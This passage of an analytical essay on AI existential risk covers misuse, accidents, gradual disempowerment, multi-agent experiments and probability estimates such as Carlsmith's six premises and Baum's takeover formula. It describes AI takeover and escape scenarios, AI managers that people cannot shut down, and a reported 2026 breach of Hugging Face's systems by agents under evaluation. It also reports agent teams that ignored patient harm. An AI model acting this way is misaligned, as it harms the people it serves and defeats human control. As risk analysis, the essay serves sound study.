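The weakest point in the argument is that nobody knows of such a recipe. A dangerous idea may also need scarce materials. Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, believed there was a very simple way to build a bomb. His remarks prompted at least two people to produce plausible designs, but as far as anyone knows nobody has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get.

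Institutions can also respond. Some biologists were working towards mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. When they understood the danger, many published a warning and abandoned the work. Nielsen calls this kind of response the best objection to his scenario and agrees that dealing with problems as they arise has worked for thousands of technologies. He doubts that it will work if capabilities jump. Even people with technical training can fail to foresee such a jump. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. The mirror bacteria case gives some support to both sides. The warning succeeded, but only a few experts could do the work at the time, and AI might greatly increase that number.

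Nielsen concludes that much alignment research makes catastrophe more likely. Training on human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become a mass-market product, which brought money and talent into the race to build superintelligence. He expects later alignment methods to have the same effect. He doesn't want uncontrolled AI and thinks some alignment work is necessary, but he thinks it would be a mistake to focus on alignment alone.

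His claim about speed is plausible, but his claim about overall risk needs more support. It depends on how much alignment also helps by preventing takeovers, making models refuse the cultist and giving defenders reliable tools. If the worry about hidden goals is correct, doing less alignment work would reduce one danger but add another.

### Is this only the dual-use problem?

Governments have long dealt with "dual-use" technology, which serves both peaceful and harmful purposes. A sceptic can say that the cultist and the factory owner are familiar criminals with a better tool. Nielsen largely agrees. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine as well as to nuclear weapons, and he doubts that people could have had the benefits without the weapons.

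AI differs from earlier dual-use technology in some ways that affect how it can be controlled. One general-purpose model might help with weapons, hacking and persuasion, whereas a centrifuge is no use for the last two. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so there may be no equivalent of scarce nuclear material for inspectors to guard. The objection therefore shows that the problem is old, but the problem may still be large. The objection is most useful as a guide to remedies, since people who want to stop the cultist can also control laboratory equipment and screen orders for genetic material, whether or not an AI model would help the cultist.

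A recent case shows that a discovery can be hazardous whatever the aims of the system involved. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, while testing models it had not yet released, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws are mathematical, so they were there long before any AI model noticed them. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the findings did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics.

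An attacker who learned how to exploit such a weakness would pose the same risk whether the model that found it had a secret ambition, was carrying out a researcher's instructions or could only answer questions. The companies' precautions mostly aim to limit who can get the knowledge. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

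Secrecy may only delay the problem, since the companies point out that laboratories outside the US are doing this research too. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, which coordinate much of the US government's work on digital security, had also reported no "immediate and widespread threat", but they expect criminals and hostile states to use advanced AI eventually. This hazard is manageable because replacement standards exist. A weakness in a standard with no known replacement would be much closer to Nielsen's recipe for ruin.

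### A good answer to the wrong question

An oracle can also cause harm when everybody involved means well. Turchin and Denkenberger list this possibility under "no agency", and *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* gives an example. Somebody asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that could power a house. The design works, and the inventor shares the plans online. Nobody thinks to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. It can, and asking the model would have revealed this. Once millions of people have the plans, nobody can withdraw them.

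In this scenario, the model hasn't malfunctioned or deceived anyone, but its safety depended on a person asking the right question. A table saw's safety also depends on its user, but the user can see the blade. People will want powerful AI most for problems they don't fully understand, where they are least likely to know what to ask. This is a reason to build the check into the system, as some saws stop automatically when they touch skin. If designers get that check right once, users don't have to ask the right question every time.

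One critic replied that any tool can hurt somebody, and that the argument for tool AI was only that it would not work against its users. Accident rates have also tended to fall as people learned to use dangerous technologies. Others argued that the example is about a vulnerable world rather than AI, because a human inventor could have published the same plans. These replies correctly separate the scenario from misalignment, but they are less reassuring about a first irreversible mistake, because nobody would have had a chance to learn from it.

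This would become an existential catastrophe only if a useful, easily built design were also devastating and everyone missed the danger until the plans had spread. Reviewers could make that oversight much less likely by asking the AI whether a powerful design could be used as a weapon before publishing it. A non-agentic system would have no reason to hide the answer, but it could be wrong, and the reviewers might be unable to follow its reasoning.

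A system could instead talk to the inventor until it was confident that he understood the consequences of sharing the plans. That might prevent the accident, but it would make the system an agent during the conversation. Yudkowsky raised the same objection to tools that explain themselves.

### False readings at machine speed

In the case of the two nuclear advisers, a government still decided to launch. Suppose instead that each state, afraid of losing its missiles in a first strike, gives its adviser direct control of them. A false reading then triggers a launch, and the rival's system detects a real attack and retaliates, even though neither program has war as a goal.

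Nielsen gives examples of people handing such decisions to machines. Guided missiles sometimes make fatal errors, and the Soviet Union designed a system called Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if an attack killed its leaders. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs helped erase more than a trillion dollars in market value in 36 minutes. Prices rebounded the same day, but there would be no such quick recovery from a nuclear exchange.

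*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes intervention as a sequence in which people detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. If that takes ten minutes and the missiles leave in two, even an official with full authority to stop the launch cannot do so in time. Switching off the AI adviser afterwards would not recall the missiles. Automatic limits can help because they can work before anyone understands what has gone wrong. For instance, a rule against launching on data from a single type of sensor would prevent some false alarms from leading to a launch, even if nobody recognised them as false.

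Spare equipment, other suppliers and emergency services keep most errors local. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an error can spread when services depend on each other, as electricity and communications did in the forecaster's blackout. Safeguards that look independent may also fail together, as a control room and its backup could if both rely on the same telephone network.

### Could humanity recover?

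Even a terrible war or blackout might leave people able to rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the two questions with a simple identity:

chance of an existential outcome through catastrophe = chance of catastrophe × (1 − chance of avoiding permanent loss if it happens)

If automated systems had a 2 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe this century, and humanity then had a 95 per cent chance of avoiding permanent loss, the existential risk by this route would be 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why evidence that AI could cause a disaster isn't enough to establish a high existential risk. Permanent losses that people bring about gradually, without any such disaster, have to be estimated separately.

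The identity also implies that a safety measure can lower the chance of catastrophe without lowering existential risk. If better automatic limits prevented half of these catastrophes, but only ones from which humanity would have recovered, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 1 per cent while the existential risk stayed at 0.1 per cent.

Extinction by accident looks especially unlikely. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes his team's search for ways AI could kill everyone. The team concluded that launching all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Deliberately engineered diseases or greenhouse gases could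 in principle kill everyone, but none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident.

The team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to have that aim, control the necessary physical systems, win people's help and hide what it was doing, and be able to continue without human support. A cult could supply the aim but would have much more trouble meeting the last requirement, because it would have to keep reaching isolated survivors after the society that fed and equipped its members had collapsed.

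*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that the RAND team considered only nuclear war, disease and climate change, and gave no reason why advanced AI would be limited to those three. This is a fair criticism of any claim to have covered every route to extinction, and a superintelligent tool might offer its owner others. It gives less support to the idea that simple error could cause extinction, because that would need an unknown route that also required no deliberate effort.

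The study also leaves out existential catastrophes that people survive. A nuclear war started by two overconfident programs could permanently end industrial civilisation, though anyone arguing this would have to explain why the survivors' descendants could never rebuild. The case of the factory owner doesn't raise this problem, because she can keep society running and only has to prevent anyone from replacing her. Of the routes considered here, deliberate misuse therefore seems the most likely to have permanent effects, and simple error the least.

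### Guarding against users and guarding against machines

If a person supplies the harmful aim, making the AI follow instructions more faithfully increases the danger, so developers need to control who can use the system and for what. For example, when OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability, it planned to release the model broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

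Such limits may not hold for long, so possible victims also have to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports on an open letter in which more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to get ready for attacks using AI. They expected hospitals and water treatment plants to be among the targets, because AI was making sophisticated attacks cheaper.

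Access rules would not have stopped the fusion inventor, who had good intentions and would have passed any background check. They also do nothing about a false reading in a missile warning system whose users are all authorised. The inventor needed somebody to review his plans, and the warning system needs slower decisions and independent sensors.

Alignment research instead addresses what the system itself pursues. Limiting access to trusted testers can keep a powerful hacking tool away from criminals, but a model with harmful aims of its own could be just as dangerous in the testers' hands.

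## Can many AI systems cause a catastrophe that none of them aims at?

Some researchers worry about a disaster in which many AI systems each do roughly what their owners want, but the combined result is ruinous. Unlike misuse, this doesn't require anyone with a harmful aim, and unlike most errors, it might not leave people who can rebuild. The war between the two nuclear advisers was a small example, since each program only estimated a probability. The larger versions involve whole economies and take years or decades.

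### Small harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* contrasts two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that a superintelligent AI system causes an abrupt disaster. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller harms weaken society over time, until a shock that it could once have absorbed causes a collapse from which it never recovers. Grey and Segerie divide systemic risks the same way in their textbook.

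Kasirzadeh explains the build-up using systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. The build-up begins with a disturbance, such as a fault in a widely used AI model, which spreads to whatever depends on the model. The damage then grows, either because other programs build on the model's false output or because the fault's effects loop back to their source. Eventually the system may reach a threshold where one more small disturbance changes it drastically, as a pane of glass shatters under slowly rising pressure.

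Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake recordings have made people doubt whatever they see, criminals break into home networks through internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators, and governments watch their citizens constantly. None of these problems would end civilisation on its own. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Small flaws in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications become serious under the strain. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and countries are too busy with their own emergencies to respond together.

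The blackout resembles the one in the forecaster story, but it strikes a weaker society. In Sienicki and Sienicki's identity, accumulated harms reduce the chance of avoiding permanent loss. If that chance fell from 95 to 70 per cent in the earlier invented example, the existential risk would rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent (0.02 × 0.30), even though catastrophes were no more frequent.

The example has two weak points. Somebody orchestrates the cyberattack, so part of the disaster is deliberate even if nobody wants the collapse. It's also unclear why the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that people recovered from earlier collapses, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. But interconnection only explains why a collapse might be fast and global.

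*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) looks more closely at how the harms would make one another worse. The argument consists of three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, together they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and the total will be enough to cause an existential catastrophe. Bales starts from a world in which no single actor dominates, people can keep up with the pace of change, and no AI agent has an insatiable goal.

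The claim about interaction is the most distinctive. Bales looks for harms that damage society's ability to deal with all the others, instead of examining every pair of harms. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens governments. Repeated attacks could exhaust the people who respond to them, much as COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people who can pay for private hospitals and gated communities might see little reason to act, and disinformation might stop everyone else from agreeing on what is wrong.

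Bales deliberately leaves out the ways AI could help, such as by improving defences against cyberattacks, and acknowledges that a dramatic accident might lead to regulation that prevents other harms. Bales therefore makes a good case that a polycrisis is possible, which is the paper's only aim, but gives no indication of how likely one is.

### Companies that serve one another

A society could also lose control while growing richer. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story about a "production web". Technology companies begin selling software that recommends more profitable business decisions. Managers discover that the software can do almost all their work, including settling disputes between employees, and companies that keep human managers fall behind.

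The most automated companies can make deals fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Suppliers of materials, builders, utilities and robot factories form a network that needs nothing from companies outside it. These companies replace their remaining workers, who receive generous retirement packages. They also stop using human-run banks, so regulators lose the records they relied on. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can persuade a court that the companies are harming consumers.

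People eventually agree that the companies' objectives do not include human survival. By then no one can shut down the factories, because they are too well defended and people depend on them too much for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out, and humanity dies out.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and then with banks that automate themselves instead of losing their customers. Each version ends the same way because competition rewards whoever automates next. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one person to leave the group. Similarly, if a government closed one company in the production web, its rivals would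 take over its business. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as improve individual AI systems.

The hardest step to believe in Critch's story is that companies stop producing things for people. Steel and robots are normally worth making because somebody at the end of a chain of sales wants a car or a house. If the AI managers served their shareholders, the shareholders could spend the profits on whatever they liked. But in the story, the companies' true objectives are opaque products of training, which suggests that the managers are misaligned in the ordinary way and that the story needs goal-directed systems after all.

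Competition might produce a similar result without misaligned managers if serving people slowed a company down. How much this matters depends on the size of the handicap. Suppose half of all capital belongs to companies that reinvest everything and grow by 10 per cent a year, and the other half to companies that pay part of their profits to people and grow by 9 per cent. After 50 years, the companies that pay people have seen their share fall to 39 per cent, but they are 74 times as large as when they started. If these payments reduce their growth to 5 per cent, their share falls to 9 per cent. A small handicap would therefore take centuries to reduce them to a small share, unless the other companies used their advantage to change the law or seize resources.

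### Labour and consent

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a more general reason to expect institutions to drift away from human interests. People influence institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, but also by being needed. A would-be tyrant is limited by the need for soldiers and officials. Similarly, companies need workers, who can strike, and governments need taxpayers, who can emigrate. AI that did all these people's work would remove this constraint, even if people kept all their rights. Some governments with large oil revenues may hint at what would follow, since they depend less on taxes and can more easily ignore the people who would otherwise pay them.

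The argument covers the economy, culture and the state. As wages disappear, people have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want. AI produces more and more of the culture that people consume, and the songs, stories and opinions that spread best may be ones that exploit human weaknesses. A state with AI officials might run very efficiently without needing its citizens to take part. When people lose influence in one area, they also find it harder to keep it in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to lobby against laws that would protect workers.

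Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people have less influence over the economy, though they may be much better off than before, like the owners of the generous companies that grew 74-fold. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer get what they need, perhaps because automated companies outbid them for land and energy. Only absolute disempowerment threatens people's survival, but they could still lose control of their future through relative disempowerment.

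Pensioners are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work, yet many governments treat them well because they vote and younger people care about them. But the officials who pay the pensions and the soldiers who might have to enforce an election result are people with parents of their own. The argument is strongest if AI replaces those officials and soldiers as well as ordinary workers.

### Groups of agents in the laboratory

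Researchers can compare a group of AI agents with a single agent doing the same job, as two studies did in the autumn of 2026, but they cannot run an economy twice to see whether it drifts.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coder agents that ran on the same model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost of care to $1,000 per patient or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a perfect program would have to treat 27 of them to reach the 95 per cent target, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient, so the agents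 had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap in the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, about 35 points for two other models, and at most about 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, agents built a news recommender and had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's ability, or its behaviour when working alone, is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

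Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who each leave it to others to help in an emergency. Coders with one module each were less likely to test the finished program on real data. Those that saw the program miss patients often ignored the problem or treated it as another agent's job. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. The same analysis explained much less of the gap on the news task.

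Letting the agents chat or review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder a safety lead, with the authority to fix any safety problem, and have the manager write down safety requirements for the whole team, which usually brought the results close to a single agent's. Because the researchers chose which teams got a safety lead, this is stronger evidence that responsibility matters than the statistical adjustment, which relied on another AI model's reading of the transcripts.

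The sepsis agents shared a goal, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested groups of agents that each served a different user, in 77 scenarios where the users had to share something. It compared these groups with one coordinator that served everybody. The table gives the results for two models as percentages. For the computing budget and the release queue, 100 is the best achievable result. For the clinic, the figure is the share of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the displaced patient.

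| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Clinic calendar | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |
| Queue for a software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |

Larger groups were more passive. When the number of agents sharing a computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the clinic, some patients gave their details over several calls. In 80 per cent of the cases where Opus 5 agents failed to book one of these patients, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Clear instructions to book urgent patients the same day, and to act on information from any caller, raised the Opus 5 agents' success rate from 71 to 95 per cent, well above the coordinator's rate.

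Agents can also fail as a group because they are too similar. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents that had to choose between two services at the same time. All of them learned that one service had just completed a job. In some groups, every agent then chose that service and the other went unused, so fewer jobs got done than if the agents had split up.

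These results are good evidence that agents that each behave well can behave badly as a group, and that a group can receive information that none of its members act on. This is one premise of the larger scenarios. The results don't establish whether such failures would accumulate over decades or resist correction, because the tasks were small and the researchers built in the conflict between goals. Real societies also have prices, courts and elections, which exist partly because groups of people fail in the same ways.

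The remedies are harder to scale up than the failures. A company can appoint a safety lead for nine agents, but nobody can appoint one for rival companies and states. Paliskara and colleagues make a similar point about shared workspaces that develop without a designer. A single AI coordinator for a whole economy might avoid the coordination failures, but it would have the same kind of power as the grid manager.

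### Would people change course?

An obvious objection to all these scenarios is that voters, owners and governments would notice what was happening and stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh's scenarios and those of Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse. Societies in these scenarios slide towards disaster "without meaningful opposition", although people have often fought over new technologies and changed how those technologies developed. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention opening a door that people can decide not to walk through.

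People also react to what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, workers who expect to become unnecessary might organise while employers still need them. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by the mere approach of superhuman AI, and thinks this break could be more disruptive than the technology.

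The criticism is mostly fair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries during the decline, but she doesn't explain what would make them fail. Still, opposition to the decline wouldn't necessarily reverse it. A government that faced strikes and riots might automate its police sooner, and one that feared a rival might automate its army sooner. Jedlička's argument makes a smooth, quiet decline less likely, but a violent one is still quite possible.

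Kulveit and colleagues reply that people might notice the harm and still be unable to do much about it. A strike costs an employer nothing if machines already do the work, and a boycott by people with little money is easy to ignore. If they are right, people have the most leverage early on, when the harm is hardest to see.

Readers of Critch's post objected that people would by then have AI advisers too, and that an adviser that really served a company's board would presumably warn it about where the production web was heading. Critch answered that the board might already know. Consulting the board takes time, so every board tells its AI manager to decide more by itself, while wishing that all the other boards would stop doing so. An honest adviser could therefore explain the problem accurately without helping any board escape it.

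But besides giving warnings, good advisers could draft an agreement between the companies, check that everyone was keeping to it, and find terms that human negotiators would miss. The main point in dispute is probably whether AI improves rivals' ability to cooperate as quickly as it improves their ability to compete. The experimental evidence is mixed. Paliskara and colleagues found that Opus 5 agents sharing a computing budget reached 30 per cent of the best result when they could exchange messages and only 7 per cent when they couldn't. In the clinic, where the agents could already see one another's notes, they did better without messages.

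### What would make the loss permanent?

A drift that people could reverse after 50 bad years would not be an existential catastrophe. For it to be one, something would have to keep people from taking back control. In a machine takeover, the machines do this, but it is less obvious what would stop people if none of the AI systems aimed to keep power.

Other obstacles could also keep people from shutting the systems down, even if no AI system has a goal of its own. People might depend so heavily on automated farms and factories that switching them off would cause a famine. The few humans who still benefited might defend the system. A country that gave up its AI systems might lose a war to one that kept them. In one version of the production web, governments don't act because closing the companies would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them. But people could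 rebuild their own farms over a generation, the humans who benefit will eventually die, and rivals sometimes sign treaties, so these obstacles seem less likely to last forever than a capable system that works to stay in control.

Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* distinguishes three kinds of human disempowerment. Domination, as in Sparrow's argument, means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives, for instance because they can't get food or shelter. Disenfranchisement means that humanity has lost its influence over how civilisation develops. The paper is about AI systems that actively seize power, and it concludes that they would have to become extremely powerful to cause the most radical kinds of disempowerment. Gradual scenarios lead to disenfranchisement more easily, since people can hand over one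 decision after another without meeting any resistance. Going on to incapacitate people would be harder, because the systems would have to keep depriving them of necessities while they tried to stop it.

A gradual loss of control could also lead to a takeover. In the polycrisis paper, Bales describes three possible endings: a few people hold extreme power, AI systems make the important decisions with nobody in charge, or AI systems seize control. A takeover would be easier in a society already in crisis. AI systems might already run the army and the economy, so they would need less ability to succeed, and a weaker preference for power could be enough to motivate an attempt. A divided government would also be slower to stop them. The grid manager's takeover might come at the end of a crisis that began with unemployment and disinformation.

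### Are these scenarios free of agency?

The production web contains many agents. Each company's AI manager looks for profitable deals and tries another supplier when one fails to deliver. But no agent seems to aim at the final outcome, unless the whole web counts as an agent.

Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. Such a group has something like beliefs and goals, and acts on them, and its attitudes needn't match those of its members. To see how, suppose that three AI systems run a company that will build a factory only if demand is going to rise and the local water supply will last:

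| | Will demand rise? | Will the water last? | Build the factory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System B | Yes | No | No |
| System C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company takes a vote on each of the two questions and follows its rule, it builds the factory, although two of its three systems think it shouldn't. An outsider who knew the company's procedures could predict this decision better than one who only counted the systems in favour of building.

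Drexler, who proposed supplying advanced AI as many bounded services, rejects the common assumption that a collection of AI agents amounts to a single agent. There is no standard way to combine the agents' utility functions. The agents may also compete for the same job or criticise one another's plans, and customers benefit from both.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. List and Pettit agree that combining individual preferences is very difficult, and they take this as a reason to study the group's attitudes separately. For example, a company can pursue profit while its departments fight over the budget. But a collection of agents is itself an agent only if it has some way of forming common judgements and acting on them. Each company in the production web has one, but the web as a whole has no board, vote or plan, only competition that removes slow companies. The web might still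 pass Dennett's test for agency, because treating it as if it wanted more production might predict its growth quite well. But Critch advises against calling such processes agents, because the confusion would outweigh the benefit.

The answer affects what a government should expect when it intervenes. If the web were an agent, it might see a tax on automation coming and hide its factories, or behave well until the inspectors left. A competitive process can't foresee anything, so a rule that changed the rewards for every company at once could redirect it. The government would still face opposition, because each company could foresee the tax and might lobby against it to protect its profits. Some of that lobbying would look coordinated even if the companies had never agreed on anything.

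## What should a risk analysis assume about goals?

Governments and companies have to plan for advanced AI before anyone knows whether it will have goals of its own. Their analysts can assume that it will, estimate how likely that is, or look for measures that make sense either way. The choice affects how large the risk appears and which disasters count towards it.

### Six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 argument puts a number on one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power because of a problem with their objectives. It has six premises about the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the probability of the whole sequence:

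| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
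| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent.

The assumption about goals is mostly in the first two premises, which together have a probability of 52 per cent. The probabilities of the other four multiply to 9.9 per cent. Someone who thinks the spread of AI agents has already settled the first two premises would put the risk at about 10 per cent, even if they were no more pessimistic than Carlsmith about alignment.

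Carlsmith doubted the second premise mainly because planning and strategic awareness might turn out not to be very useful. Collections of specialised systems might do the work instead, much as Drexler proposed. Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate explicitly excludes such futures, even if somebody uses the specialised systems to seize power, so it does not cover all existential risk from AI.

Carlsmith's estimate was also rough. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his best guess moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. He worried too that a long list of premises can push an estimate down, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. A three-premise version also came to about 5 per cent, but this was a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of six.

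### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from four ways humanity might survive, which they call "survival stories". Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If powerful AI does arrive, its goals might lead it to spare humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. AI destroys humanity only if all four stories fail. To take an invented figure, if each had a 50 per cent chance of coming true once the previous ones had failed, the chance of destruction would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent.

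The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that there may be other survival stories, in which case this method gives only an upper bound. For example, several superintelligent systems might restrain one another. A fifth story with a 50 per cent chance would halve the result to 3 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues accept the point in principle but doubt they have missed much. They compare their method to working out whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, which can give a good estimate even if the list is incomplete.

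One possible missing story is that AI becomes extremely powerful but has no goals at all. This doesn't fit easily under any of the four, since the third is about what the AI's goals are and the fourth is about catching systems with bad goals. The omission may reflect the philosophers' own views, because at least one of them thinks today's language models already have beliefs, desires and intentions.

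The upper bound also covers only destruction by powerful AI. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the United States and China might fight a nuclear war over an AI race without either building such a system. Omitting such disasters makes their figure too low as an estimate of everything that could go wrong, although omitting survival stories makes it too high.

### Separating ability from aims

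Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, gives ability and goals separate places in a short formula:

risk of takeover catastrophe = chance that AI could take over × chance that it would do so, with catastrophic results, if it could

The first factor depends on six abilities of the AI system: increasing its own intelligence, planning strategically, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and earning money. The second depends on whether the system has dangerous goals. Baum concentrates on ability because a system's plans for the world matter only if the system can take control of the world.

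In 2024 Baum found that language models fell well short, especially in planning. When researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that would still make sense with its words in reverse order, it offered "We need both to survive", which does not. He also found it reassuring that models helped human hackers but did not seem able to carry out whole operations alone. These findings are now out of date. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Baum had recommended tougher regulation if warning signs like this appeared.

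Baum's formula is more durable than his findings because an analyst can raise the first factor without changing the second. But the two factors are connected. Baum notes that a model that doesn't understand the outside world might never plan to seize resources, and probably couldn't take over anyway. Harmless behaviour in weak models is therefore poor evidence about the second factor, which concerns systems strong enough to take over, and nobody has such a system to study.

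A fault tree can show how such conditions combine. Anthony Barrett and Baum drew one in 2017 for superintelligence that arises by repeatedly improving itself. An AND gate means an event needs all of its causes, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. Baum's formula amounts to a single AND gate, because takeover catastrophe needs both the ability and the aims. A tree covering every kind of AI catastrophe would need an OR gate above it, with misuse, error and gradual loss of control as the other inputs. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying capability, autonomy and access in one universal formula, because a person can do severe harm with a system that has very little autonomy.

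### What one route leaves out

An invented example shows how much the OR gate matters. Suppose that goal-directed AI arises with probability *p* and, if it does, causes an existential catastrophe with a probability of 10 per cent. Routes that need no goals add an independent risk of 3 per cent. Humanity has to escape both, so:

total risk = 1 − (1 − 0.10 × *p*) × (1 − 0.03)

If *p* is 0.5, the chance of avoiding both is 0.95 × 0.97, or 92.1 per cent, so the risk is 7.9 per cent.

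| *p* | Goal-directed route only | Other routes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 3% | 7.9% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 3% | 11.7% |

The middle row is close to Carlsmith's original estimates of 52 per cent for the first two premises and 9.9 per cent for the rest. The 3 per cent figure has no such source.

An analyst who counts only the goal-directed route reports no risk when *p* is 0, although the true risk is 3 per cent. One who counts only the other routes always reports 3 per cent, which is about a quarter of the true figure when *p* is 0.9. Both errors come from leaving out routes, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal them.

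Whether the routes are independent makes little difference to the total risk if their separate risks stay at 5 and 3 per cent. The total would be 8 per cent if the two catastrophes could never happen in the same future, and 5 per cent if the less likely one happened only in futures where the more likely one did too.

Dependence matters more if goal-directed AI changes the size of the other risk. Capable agents would also be useful to criminals and tyrants, so the other routes might, for example, have a 5 per cent risk in a world with goal-directed AI and only 1 per cent in a world without it. The total would then hardly change at *p* = 0.5, where it would be 7.8 per cent, but it would fall from 3 to 1 per cent at *p* = 0 and rise to about 13 per cent at *p* = 0.9. The other routes could also raise the 10 per cent figure, since Bales's polycrisis argument implies that a society already in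 trouble would be easier to take over.

### Can the evidence supply the probability?

Two reviews try to assess the evidence for the goal-directed route, but neither gives a value for *p*. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, defines goal-directedness as pursuing goals consistently over long periods. Hadshar treats it as a precondition and mostly leaves it outside the review, which focuses on whether capable systems would have the wrong goals and would seek power to achieve them. Hadshar concludes that the evidence is "concerning but inconclusive".

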